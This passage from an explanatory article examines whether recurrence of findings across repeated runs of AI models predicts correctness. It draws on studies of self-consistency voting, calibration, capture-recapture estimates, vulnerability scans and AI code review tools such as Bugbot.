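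The guarantee comes from the labelled examples, not from the repetition. It would hold even if the scores were random, but a score that separates true claims from false ones poorly makes the method remove more true claims. It also doesn't limit how many true claims are lost, since an empty answer contains no errors and counts as a success. A code reviewer who wanted the same guarantee would need labelled findings from similar code, and still wouldn't know how many real bugs the threshold had filtered out.

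Researchers also disagree about how to count samples that don't mention a claim. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) describes two formulas. One divides the number of samples that support the claim by the total number of samples. The other divides it by the number that either support or contradict the claim. If three of 20 samples support a claim, one contradicts it and 16 don't mention it, the first formula gives 0.15 and the second gives 0.75. The second formula doesn't lower a bug's score because most runs never opened the file containing it, but it gives a finding from a single run a perfect score of 1 if no other run mentioned it.

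Agreement between claims is also used to train models. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes a method that scores a model's answers by whether their claims recur in other samples, then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answers. If this training also makes a common false claim more frequent, later samples will agree on it more often without any new evidence for it.

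### Weighted votes and trained aggregators

A plain vote counts every sample equally. In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to samples in which the model was more confident, as measured by the probability it had assigned to each response. PaLM scored 74.1 percent on GSM8K with weights adjusted for response length and 74.4 percent with a plain vote. The weights were nearly equal because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

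*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) looks for a better signal in the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have chosen at each step. It hypothesizes that the model is more confident when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens than when it is spread evenly. Even a good measure of confidence would not expose an error the model makes confidently.

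Another option is to have a separate model score each solution and weight the votes by those scores. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, tested this on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. They sampled solutions from the small model Qwen3-1.7B in sets of eight. A plain vote was correct 45.9 percent of the time, but a vote weighted by the scores of a 72-billion-parameter model was correct 38.5 percent of the time. On the 2024 competition, with Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode switched off, the same weighting raised accuracy from 18.1 to 26.5 percent. Weighting by a separate model's scores may therefore help most when the sampled solutions are poor.

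Zhao and colleagues got better results by replacing vote counting with a model that reads the solutions. Their aggregator, AggLM, receives the problem and all eight solutions, checks them for mistakes and writes a final solution, which may use an answer that only one sample gave. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The training set included every case where the most common answer was wrong, plus half as many where it was right. AggLM did worse when they trained it only on cases where the most common answer was wrong, or when they included every case where it was right.

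On AIME 2025, AggLM was correct 50.0 percent of the time, about four percentage points more than the vote. At least one of the eight solutions was correct in 61.4 percent of cases, so many correct minority answers still went unused. The base model, given the same instructions but not the training, scored 44.9 percent, slightly below the vote. AggLM also improved results on solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, by about 1 to 8 points across four competitions.

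AggLM, which reads the solutions, gained most over a plain vote when even the most common answer had few votes. When most samples agreed, it did about as well as a plain vote. A reviewer with a long list of findings that each appeared only once also has few votes to count. If a finding explains how the fault arises, the reviewer can evaluate that explanation, just as one can evaluate a mathematical solution. But AggLM was trained on about 40,000 problems with known answers, and a comparable collection of verified and refuted bug reports would be harder to assemble.

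### Is agreement still calibrated in reasoning models?

Most of the evidence that agreement is well calibrated comes from older models. AI companies now tune their models extensively with reinforcement learning, and the models reason at length before they answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) found that both changes can make agreement an unreliable sign of accuracy.

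Nakkiran and colleagues first explain why the probability a model gives an answer should match how often that answer is right. A base model, which has only been trained to predict text, improves by assigning more probability to what actually comes next. Suppose that on some group of questions it gives its most likely answer a probability of 70 percent, but that answer is right only 60 percent of the time. The model would predict text better if it lowered that probability, so training tends to close the gap. For this to work, the model must be able to estimate how likely it is to reach each answer before it starts writing. That is hard when the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning it has not yet written. They prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments.

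The experiments compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. The models answered with a single word, a full sentence or a chain of thought. Only base models were reliably well calibrated, and only when they answered without a chain of thought.

Lyu and colleagues used a different measure, the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration. They found that asking for an explanation first improved this score. Reasoning can do that while making calibration worse, so the two studies' findings can both hold. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time and always 60 percent confident is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always fully confident is overconfident by ten percentage points, yet its Brier score is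 0.10. The studies agree about instruction tuning. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, the agreement score of the base model Mistral-7B had a Brier score of 0.183, and that of its instruction-tuned version had a worse one of 0.216.

The agents that review code combine this kind of tuning with long reasoning, so a finding that nine out of ten runs report does not have a 90 percent chance of being true. Recurrence could still help a reviewer decide which findings to check first. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests of instruction-tuned models, semantic entropy ranked most wrong answers as less certain than right ones. Turning that ranking into probabilities would require labelled findings from the same model on similar code. Asking the model for a percentage instead is unreliable, because models often overstate their confidence and reinforcement learning can make this worse (*Position*, 2026).

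### From single answers to lists of findings

When a question has one answer, voting selects the most common answer, so one with 30 percent of the samples can win if the rest are scattered over many wrong answers. But any number of findings can be true at once, so a reviewer has to set a fixed threshold instead of picking a winner. If the threshold is six runs out of ten, a real bug that appears in 30 percent of runs has only about a 5 percent chance of meeting it, however scattered the false findings are.

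Measures of disagreement can also mislead when several answers are right. If a program has ten bugs and each of ten runs reports a different one, the entropy of the reports is 2.30, the same as if the model had invented ten different answers to one question. Runs can also agree when there are several right answers. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (2023) found that models can choose the same correct answer fairly consistently while giving substantial probability to other correct answers. A model could likewise report the same bug in every run and rarely mention another it can also find.

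Runs are less likely to agree by chance when there are more possible answers. Two random guesses agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, but almost never on which line of a 10,000-line program contains a bug. So when two runs report the same unusual fault in the same place, chance is an unlikely explanation. Either the fault is real, or something about the code or the model makes that mistake more likely.

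Short factual answers are also much easier to match. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), GPT-4o judged which answers were correct and which pairs meant the same thing. On 300 sampled judgments, its agreement with human annotators was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Bug reports are harder to match, so counts of recurring findings contain matching errors that counts of trivia answers largely avoid.

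## What happens when the same vulnerability scan is repeated?

In 2026, several research teams had AI models scan the same code for vulnerabilities more than once and counted how often each finding reappeared. Unlike researchers who study voting on arithmetic problems, these teams had no complete answer key, so each had to decide which findings to treat as real. They used different criteria, which partly explains why their results differ.

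### Snyk's five scans of each application

Tal and colleagues at the security company Snyk ran the most direct test. They used ten small web applications written in JavaScript, the largest with fewer than 400 lines. Their reference set was the 44 vulnerabilities that the company's own scanner, Snyk Code, reports in these applications. Snyk Code is a static analyser, which applies fixed rules to source code without running it. Five configurations of Anthropic's Claude then scanned each application five times with the same prompt, for 250 runs in total.

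In the table, a finding is "matched" if Tal and colleagues credited it to a vulnerability in the reference set, and "unmatched" otherwise. They counted each configuration separately, so a vulnerability that all five configurations found adds five to the total.

| Recurrence | Matched | Unmatched | Matched share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five runs | 134 | 22 | 86% |
| One to four runs | 24 | 139 | 15% |
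| Total | 158 | 161 | 50% |

This calculation assumes for now that matched findings are true and unmatched ones are false. Of the true findings, 84.8 percent (134 of 158) appeared in all five runs, compared with 13.7 percent of the false ones (22 of 161). The likelihood ratio for a finding with perfect recurrence is therefore 84.8/13.7, or about 6. The odds that a finding from the union is true start at 158 to 161, or about even, and multiplying them by 6 gives odds of about 6 to 1, which is the 86 percent in the table. For a finding that was absent from at least one run, the ratio is about 0.18, and the probability falls to 15 percent.

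The ratio of 6 is an average over configurations that behaved very differently.

| Configuration | Matched, in all five runs | Unmatched, in all five runs | Likelihood ratio | Matched share of all findings | Matched share of five-run findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 25 of 25 | 3 of 5 | 1.7 | 83% | 89% |
| Opus 4.6 High | 25 of 26 | 3 of 6 | 1.9 | 81% | 89% |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 26 of 35 | 6 of 36 | 4.5 | 49% | 81% |
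| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 29 of 36 | 5 of 60 | 9.7 | 38% | 85% |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 29 of 36 | 5 of 54 | 8.7 | 40% | 85% |

Recurrence was most informative for the two Sonnet configurations, which reported many unmatched findings that appeared in some runs but not others. For Opus 4.6 Medium, 83 percent of all findings were matched, and keeping only those that recurred in every run raised this to just 89 percent. The likelihood ratios for Opus 4.6 are very uncertain because they rest on five and six unmatched findings. Still, a reviewer can't apply one model's likelihood ratio to another, even when both models come from the same company.

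The matching rules also favour matched findings, because only unmatched ones had to keep the same file and line to count as recurring. The 139 unmatched findings that did not appear in every run account for 245 reports. Suppose half of those findings, and half of the reports, really belonged to findings that appeared in all five runs but at different lines. They would combine into about 24 findings. The share of unmatched findings that appear in all five runs would then rise from 14 percent to about 40 percent, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to about 2. Tal and colleagues do not report how often line numbers shifted, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

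Another problem is that an unmatched finding can be true. Tal and colleagues warn that their reference set contains only what Snyk Code reports, and they discuss two unmatched SQL injection reports that recurred in every run on their applications, one false and the other probably real. If a third of the 139 unmatched findings that appeared in only some runs were real, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.4, and 43 percent of all findings that appeared in only some runs would be true, instead of 15 percent. In their post about the benchmark, Tal and colleagues propose adding a separate reference set that outsiders can review.

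The reference set probably also contains a disproportionate share of easy vulnerabilities. Fixed rules and language models both work best on faults with a recognisable pattern. Every configuration found all the reference examples of command injection, hardcoded passwords and SQL injection in every run. Average recall ranged from 8 to 48 percent for missing resource limits, where the fault is the absence of a safeguard. The high recurrence of matched findings may therefore show only that easy faults recur, which doesn't establish that true findings generally do.

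Tal and colleagues also ran Snyk Code five times on each application, and it reported exactly the same findings every time. A deterministic tool repeats its mistakes as well as its correct findings, so perfect recurrence can't distinguish between them. The closer a model is to being deterministic, the less the recurrence of its findings shows about whether they are true. Repeated omissions are just as uninformative. On the largest application, Opus 4.6 High scored the same in all five runs and missed every path traversal vulnerability in the reference set each time.

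### Confirmed flaws in a larger codebase

Real vulnerabilities recur much less often when the model has more code to search. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 combinations of a model and the agent software that runs it. Each combination twice scanned about 150 source files from a production system that passes requests to language models from various providers. The system's vulnerabilities were not public at the time.

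The researchers' matching rule grouped findings by root cause. Each model first rechecked its own findings and discarded those it no longer classified as valid. A model from a different family then reviewed the rest, and the researchers' pipeline tried to confirm them with a proof of concept. This process confirmed 265 distinct security flaws across all the runs. Some may matter less in practice, because a maintainer could accept the risk or already be blocking the attack elsewhere.

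GLM-5.3, the model that found the most, reported 127 confirmed flaws in its first run and 115 in its second, with 82 in both. So 78 of its 160 distinct confirmed flaws appeared in only one run. Adding up the figures for all 24 combinations gives almost the same share, 49 percent. In Snyk's test, by contrast, 85 percent of the matched findings appeared in all five runs, so at least that share would appear in both runs of any pair.

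The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this gap. Snyk's applications were small enough for a model to read completely, and Snyk counted a reference vulnerability as found if a finding matched its type alone. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, a flaw also counted as absent if the model found it and then wrongly rejected it when re-examining its findings. They do not report how often the rejected findings recurred, so we cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from their data. But a vote threshold would have discarded many real flaws, since keeping only what both runs reported would have cut GLM-5.3's confirmed flaws from 160 to 82.

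Comparing models by repeatability would also be misleading. Galea Curmi and Wilde measured repeatability with the Jaccard index, the number of confirmed flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in either. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. Gemma-4-31B, a small model, had the highest index but found only 23 confirmed flaws in two runs, and about 21 percent of the security findings it kept were rejected or unresolved on review. GPT-5.6 Sol had an index of 0.58 but found 120 confirmed flaws, and only about 6 percent of its findings were rejected or unresolved.

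### Ten scans of Pillow

In both of these studies, a finding could be absent because the model never considered the code. The IBM paper *The History Is the Detector* removes most of that uncertainty. In each of ten runs, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini judged the same 8,115 suspicious places in an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. The model gave most places the same verdict every time, but nearly all of those were places it judged harmless. It was much less consistent about the places it reported as bugs.

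Each run reported between 125 and 147 locations, so the number of findings was fairly stable, but the locations differed from run to run. Together, the ten runs reported 243 distinct locations, of which 56 appeared in every run, 55 in only one, and 132 in two to nine runs. An average run contained 55 percent of the 243. If every location had a 55 percent chance of appearing in each run, fewer than one would be expected to appear in all ten runs, and only about one in exactly one run. The chance of detection must therefore have varied widely between locations, with some almost certain to appear and others unlikely to.

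A missing finding is also more informative here than in an open-ended scan. Across all runs, the model left one of the 243 locations out of its findings 1,087 times. In 1,061 of those cases it explicitly judged the location harmless, and in the other 26 it declined to decide. So when a finding appears in only one run of this experiment, the model has usually considered and rejected it in the other nine.

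The IBM researchers found that agreement within a run predicts agreement between runs. One run can judge the same location several times, for instance when different detection rules flag it. Locations judged to be bugs more than once in a run appeared in all ten runs 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for those judged to be bugs only once. A reviewer could therefore use a single scan to estimate which findings would recur. But this predicts only whether the model will repeat a finding, and both kinds of agreement could come from the same misreading of the code.

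Nobody checked whether the 243 locations contained real bugs, because these scans stopped before the stage in which IBM's system tries to trigger each fault. The only evidence of whether the model's findings are true comes from 21 vulnerabilities that were disclosed and fixed after this version of Pillow was released. Sixteen of them never reached the model, because the rules failed to select fourteen as suspicious places and a filter removed two more. Of the five that the model judged, a typical run reported one, while the ten runs together reported four.

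These figures suggest that the known vulnerabilities recurred less often than other findings. If the average run reported about one of the four, the ten runs contained about ten such reports, so each vulnerability appeared in about 2.5 runs on average, compared with 5.5 for all 243 locations. In that case, at most one of the four can have appeared in five or more runs, and a majority vote would have discarded at least three.

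Four vulnerabilities are too few to establish a general pattern. They are also likely to be unusually hard to find, since they were still undiscovered in this version of a widely used library. Snyk's reference set is probably biased toward vulnerabilities that are easier to find. Together, the two studies fit the earlier worked example, in which easy bugs recur in nearly every run and deep ones are hard to distinguish from passing errors.

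The researchers also ran other models once each on the 8,115 places. A single gpt-5-mini run contained 78 percent of the locations that GPT-5.5 reported, and the ten runs together contained nearly all of them. But agreement between these two OpenAI models doesn't establish that the findings are true. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight locations, against 127 for GPT-5.5 and an average of 134 for gpt-5-mini. Either Sonnet missed many real bugs, or many of the other models' findings are false, or both, and more runs of gpt-5-mini would not settle which.

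Recurrence also depends on the software around the model. When the researchers scanned the same version of Pillow ten times with OpenAI's Codex security tool, the findings overlapped much less between runs. They caution that the two systems report findings at different stages, so this comparison is weak evidence of which is more accurate.

### Estimating what no run has reported

Each new scan of Pillow added fewer locations than the last. The second added 32 on average and the third 18. Three runs found 76 percent of the locations found across all ten, and five found 86 percent. The IBM researchers estimated how many locations all ten runs had missed using Chao2, a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species or animals a survey has missed.

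The formula belongs to a family of methods called capture-recapture. Suppose trappers catch 40 rabbits, mark them and release them. They later catch 30, of which 20 have marks. Two thirds of the second catch is marked, so the first catch probably contained about two thirds of the population, which makes the population about 60. This calculation assumes every rabbit is equally easy to catch. If some are harder to catch, both catches will contain mostly the easy ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

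Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, derived an estimate that allows for such differences. In terms of repeated scans, it is

estimated total = *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

where *S* is the number of distinct findings in the union, *n* is the number of runs, *Q*₁ is the number of findings that appeared in exactly one run, and *Q*₂ is the number that appeared in exactly two. Chao's original version leaves out the factor (*n* − 1)/*n*, which matters only when there are few runs.

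The numbers of findings seen once and twice can be used to estimate how many have not been seen at all. Suppose every finding appears in λ runs on average, where λ is small compared with the number of runs. The shares that appear in zero, one and two runs are then approximately e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. Squaring the second and dividing by twice the third gives e^−λ, the share that appears in no run. Chao showed that when λ differs between findings, the same calculation gives a lower bound on the number still unseen. *STADS* (2018), which applies such estimators to software testing, adds that the estimate is unbiased only if the unseen items and those seen once are about equally easy to detect.

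Chao tested the formula on populations of known size. In one experiment, researchers had put 135 wild rabbits in a fenced enclosure and set traps for 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice, so Chao's formula estimated the population at 76 + 43²/(2 × 16), or about 134. Two older methods, which assume all the rabbits are equally easy to catch, gave 96 and 97.

A single estimate can still be far off. Another researcher had recorded samples of Edinburgh's 420 taxis, and Chao applied the formula to 14 sets of these data, each with five sampling occasions. The estimates averaged about 399 but ranged from 253 to 691.

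For Pillow, *S* is 243, *n* is 10 and *Q*₁ is 55. *The History Is the Detector* gives an estimate of about 302, which corresponds to a *Q*₂ of 23:

243 + 0.9 × 55² / (2 × 23) ≈ 302

By this estimate, ten runs had found about 80 percent of the locations that the scanner could report, and about 59 remained unseen.

There are reasons to treat 302 as a rough minimum. Chao designed the formula for animals that are rarely caught and warned that it may fail when the average chance of capture is high, and the average Pillow location appeared in more than half of the runs. The formula also assumes that each capture is independent of the others, but the model's verdicts on locations in the same batch tended to change together. One unusual judgment could therefore add several one-off findings and raise the estimate.

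More importantly, Chao2 estimates how many findings the scanner can report, whether true or false. In the earlier worked example, five of the 50 possible findings appear in nearly every run, and three of those are real bugs. The other 45, five deep bugs and 40 errors, each have only a 5 percent chance of appearing in a run. After eight runs, the union is expected to contain about 20 findings, with 12.6 seen once and 2.3 seen twice. The formula gives a total of 50, which is correct. But of the estimated 30 unseen findings, only about three are real bugs and 27 are errors. A reviewer who took the estimate as a count of undiscovered vulnerabilities would overstate their number about ninefold.

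The matching rule affects the estimate too. The formula predicts at least 107 more findings when applied to Snyk's 161 unmatched findings, of which 80 appeared once and 24 twice. Some of those would be new claims, but others would be old claims reported at a different line, which Snyk's strict rule counts as new. The Pillow study largely avoids this problem because every run judges the same fixed list of places.

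Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 in inspections, where people read documents or code to look for faults, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Inspectors take the place of trapping nights. The overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many faults remain, which helps a team decide whether to inspect again. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were much too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the remaining faults, because software development does not fully meet its assumptions. They proposed using past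 experience to correct the estimate.

When the "inspectors" are two runs of one model, the estimate cannot count flaws that the model never reports, and Galea Curmi and Wilde's figures show how large the underestimate can be. Their findings had already passed review, so false reports are less of a concern. GLM-5.3 found 127 and 115 confirmed flaws, with 82 in common, and the rabbit calculation gives 127 × 115/82, or about 178 in total. Yet the 24 combinations together found 265 confirmed flaws in the same code. The estimate was therefore at least 87 too low, probably because GLM-5.3 had little or no chance of finding many of the missing flaws.

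### When every run misses the same flaw

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four plug-ins for WordPress, a system for building websites. Each plug-in had one known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Each model received five prompts per plug-in, for a total of 20 tasks, and attempted every task three times. Two of the researchers then read the reports to see whether each contained the known vulnerability.

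A model counted as consistent on a task if it found the vulnerability in all three attempts or missed it in all three. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Found in each round (of 20) | Consistent tasks (of 20) | Found at least once (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10, 10, 9 | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9, 10, 9 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11, 14, 13 | 15 | 15 |
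| MiniMax M2.5 | 10, 7, 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7, 7, 7 | 10 | 11 to 13 |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 7, 6, 9 | 10 | 11 to 14 |

Gemini was the most consistent, mostly because it missed the same vulnerabilities each time. It found the vulnerability in all three attempts on nine tasks and never found it on ten, so repeating its scans added almost nothing. Qwen 3.5 found seven vulnerabilities in every round, but its result changed between attempts on half of the tasks. Gemini found more vulnerabilities in each round, but over all three rounds Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability at least once on more tasks. A less consistent model can therefore gain more from repeated scans.

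The study provides little evidence about whether recurring findings are true, because the 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings and Neef and colleagues checked only for the four known vulnerabilities. They recommend running a scan several times to get reliable results. Their data support repeating scans to find more vulnerabilities, but cannot show whether a finding that appears three times is more likely to be true than one that appears once.

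Repeating the scan did not help at all with Responsive Lightbox, a plug-in that displays images in a pop-up window. All six models missed, in all 90 attempts, a flaw that let an attacker plant a script in a comment, to run later in other people's browsers. The plug-in first escapes the comment, converting special characters so that a browser will not treat them as code, but then edits the escaped text in a way that makes an attack possible again. In the reasoning logs, the models that examined this code noted the escaping and concluded that the attack was impossible. Neef and colleagues suggest that some may also have skipped the code because the flaw is exploitable only if the site's administrator turns on an optional setting.

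The models generally did better when the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for. For Responsive Lightbox, two of the five prompts named the type, but the models still reported nothing.

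## Does combining several passes improve AI code review?

Running several passes of an AI code reviewer finds more real problems, but there is much less evidence that agreement between passes makes the comments more accurate. The reviewer comments on a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a program, before a developer merges it. It usually has less to read than a vulnerability scanner, and each review is cheap enough that a company can run several passes on every pull request and combine the results. The company can count how many passes reported each bug and drop the bugs reported least often, or give all the reviews to a model that writes a single new one.

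### Bugbot's eight passes

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor of the same name, brought its review tool Bugbot out of beta in July 2025. A post on the company's forum, *Bug bot efficiency*, quotes Cursor's description of the launch version, which ran eight passes in parallel and shuffled the order of the changes for each one. Bugbot grouped similar bugs, dropped those that only one pass had found, and merged each remaining group into one description. It then removed unwanted categories such as compiler warnings, used a validator model to catch false positives, and left out bugs it had posted in earlier reviews.

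Cursor called the vote a majority vote, but a bug had to appear in only two of the eight passes, and a majority would be five. A bug with a 30 percent chance of appearing in any one pass has a 74 percent chance of appearing in at least two of eight, but only a 6 percent chance of appearing in at least five. Any finding, true or false, with more than about a 4 percent chance of appearing in one pass is more likely to meet the two-pass threshold than to appear in a single pass.

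The rule therefore works more like a trimmed union than a majority vote. In the earlier worked example, the same threshold removed most of the false findings added by the extra runs, but the remaining list was no more accurate than a single run's. Cursor chose its design after weeks of qualitative testing, and its description doesn't include a figure for how much the vote contributed.

### The resolution rate

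Cursor later began measuring Bugbot by its resolution rate, the share of the bugs it flags that developers fix before merging. An AI judge examines the final code changes to decide which bugs they fixed. According to *Building a better Bugbot*, a Cursor forum summary of the company's own account, the rate rose from about 52 percent to over 70 percent across some 40 major experiments, and the number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled.

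Together, these figures show that developers fixed twice as many of Bugbot's findings while the number they left unresolved hardly changed. At 52 percent, every 100 resolved bugs came with about 92 unresolved ones. At 70 percent, 200 resolved bugs came with about 86. The rate therefore did not rise just because Bugbot reported fewer bugs.

Voting can't explain this rise, because Bugbot already used it at its July 2025 launch, when the rate was 52 percent according to Michael Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*. The biggest gain came when Cursor replaced the fixed sequence of steps with an agent that can call tools and decide which parts of the code to investigate further. Cursor also changed the prompts, which had previously tried to restrain the model, to tell the agent to pursue anything suspicious, and relied on tools and validation to remove mistakes. Cursor has since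 moved Bugbot to a new model, Composer 2.5.

The redesign changed the prompts, the tools and the order of work together, so none of this shows that voting was useless. Only a test of the same reviewer with and without voting could isolate its effect.

The resolution rate also doesn't account for bugs that Bugbot misses. In the forum thread *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass*, a user complained that new comments kept appearing over several rounds of review. A reply called this a known issue and suggested asking for another check, which could produce more findings.

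### Merging reviews with a model

*SWR-Bench* tests the other design on 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had asked for substantive changes in half of them, and these requests, about 950 in total, are the reference set. The other half had no known problems, so any comment on them counts as false. Recurrence was used to build the reference set. A model extracted the requested changes from each discussion three times, and the researchers dropped any pull request where the three results disagreed. People then checked a sample of the rest.

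The method, called Multi-Review, runs a review tool *n* times on the same pull request and puts all *n* reports into one prompt. A model then merges them into a single report, with instructions to keep valid points and discard wrong ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) distinguishes this from a union, because the merging model selects which comments to include. It can drop a comment that appears in several reports, or keep one that appears in only one.

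The main score is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is low if either of them is low. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing and merging ten reports, F1 rose from 15.25 to 21.91 percent, an improvement of about 44 percent. Recall more than doubled, from 13.91 to 30.44 percent. The precision of the merged reports follows from these two figures:

*P* = F1 × *R* / (2*R* − F1) = 21.91 × 30.44 / (60.88 − 21.91) ≈ 17.1 percent

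The gain came almost entirely from recall. Across the 1,000 pull requests, the number of known issues found rose from about 130 to 290, while the number of comments that matched no known issue rose from about 650 to 1,400. Precision stayed close to the 16.9 percent of a single review, even though the merging model had instructions to filter out errors.

Part of the gain may come from longer reports. In single reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 0.78 comments per pull request, the fewest of the 16 models tested. GPT-5 made 2.32, with a precision of 14.7 percent. In one pass, it found 35.9 percent of the known issues, which is more than ten Gemini reviews found when merged.

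Five merged reports from Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about 63 percent as much as one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a higher F1 (20.5 percent versus 19.4 percent). Merging ten reports instead of five raised F1 by only another 1.4 points.

*SWR-Bench* does not compare the accuracy of comments that many reports shared with the accuracy of those that appeared once, so these results don't show that recurring comments are more often correct. Only 27 correct detections were common to five runs of one model. The paper doesn't name the model, but even the weakest one tested found about 80 known issues in a single review of the full benchmark. If the five runs covered the same pull requests, requiring all five to agree would have discarded at least two thirds of a typical run's correct detections.

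The researchers also read 100 false positives about how the code behaves, all from reviews by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Applied a programming rule without understanding the surrounding code | 48% |
| Treated a large change as a risk in itself | 17% |
| Gave feedback too vague to act on | 16% |
| Did not know the conventions of the project or field | 13% |
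| Mistook a deliberate departure from usual practice for an error | 3% |
| Other | 3% |

In one example of the first kind, the tool warned that unpacking a variable could cause a type error, although the same change had built that variable as a tuple, which is safe to unpack. Another pass might notice this, because the evidence is in the code under review. More passes are less likely to correct an error that comes from not knowing a project's conventions, since each pass starts with the same gap in knowledge. The third category of "false positives" includes comments that may be useless without being untrue.

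### Union and voting compared

Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* reports tests on 136 known bugs from five repositories. Kodus, which makes an AI review tool, first ran its bug finder several times and combined the findings from all the runs. In a separate experiment, it asked several verifier models to refute each finding and kept the finding only if a majority decided in its favour. The table compares these results with Multi-Review, with precision calculated from the counts.

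| Method | Known issues found | Other findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWR-Bench*, one review | about 130 | about 650 | 17% |
| *SWR-Bench*, ten reviews merged by a model | about 290 | about 1,400 | 17% |
| Kodus, standard review | 72 | 170 | 30% |
| Kodus, union of several passes | 84 | 328 | 20% |
| Kodus, before the verifiers' vote | 83 | 294 | 22% |
| Kodus, after the verifiers' vote | 52 | 159 | 25% |

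The union found 12 more bugs but also produced 158 more false positives, and F1 fell from about 38 to 31 percent. Some of the extra findings were paraphrases of one another, so a better matching rule would have reduced the number of false positives. The gain of 12 bugs is also uncertain, since results in these tests could vary by about six bugs from run to run. Kodus decided not to make the union its default and later offered it as an option for users who accept more noise.

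The verifiers' vote improved precision slightly but discarded 31 of the 83 real bugs. It kept 63 percent of the true findings and 54 percent of the false ones, so surviving the vote multiplied the odds that a finding was true by only 1.16.

This vote measured agreement among verifiers, not recurrence across passes of the bug finder. Kodus suggests that a finding from two of three passes may deserve more confidence than one from a single pass, but could not test this because its merged list did not record which pass produced each finding.

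*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared extra passes with a simpler alternative, changing the prompt. Each of its 1,000 open-source tasks is a pull request with a bug that developers later confirmed and fixed. An agent succeeds if it describes that bug in its five highest-ranked comments, so a method that finds the bug but ranks it below five weaker findings fails.

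Yang and colleagues' multi-agent designs included one in which a coordinating agent combines three or five independent reviews. These designs improved bug detection by 4.7 percent at 5.55 times the cost. A prompt that encouraged the agent to explore more improved detection by up to 5.8 percent and raised the cost by only 10 percent. The standard prompt told the agent to report only important findings, which can make it discard a real bug too early. Yang and colleagues got their best improvement by asking for a fuller list and then having the agent rank it by severity. Cursor made a similar change when it redesigned Bugbot to investigate more and filter later.

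Voting does not reliably help either when models judge finished patches. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tried votes, averages, medians and several learned ways of combining reviewers on pairs of patches. The strongest single reviewer was right on 73.5 percent of the pairs. The best combination scored one percentage point higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Combining different prompts or models can find more problems, but the findings still need filtering. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) merged two lists of candidate comments on Go code. The merged list resolved about 35 more cases than the better list alone, but it averaged 7.2 comments per case, so the researchers added a step to organise and shorten it.

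A vote across models could also remove many real bugs. Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, analysed reviews from one software team that had two to four models examine each piece of work. Of the 154 defects the team confirmed, 87 were each reported by only one model. Requiring two models to agree would therefore have discarded 56 percent of the confirmed defects. Stone did not have repeated runs of the same model, so the figure may not apply to Bugbot's kind of vote.

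### Does a fix show that the finding was true?

Most of these studies count a finding as correct only if it matches something a person did, such as fixing a bug or asking for a change. A match is evidence that the finding mattered to someone, but an imperfect measure of whether it was true.

When developers had resolved 52 percent of the bugs Bugbot reported, Zhao took the rest to be false positives. But a developer may leave a real bug in place because it is minor, a deadline is near or someone plans to fix it later. The resolution rate also depends on who is using the tool. Zhao reports a rate of 78 percent for Bugbot and 31 percent for Google's Gemini Code Assist, but the two tools reviewed different pull requests, so some of the gap may come from differences between the developers and projects.

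Paina and colleagues estimated from the pace of maintainers' fixes that more than two thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would remain unfixed for at least a decade. These bugs would all count as false positives by Zhao's reasoning.

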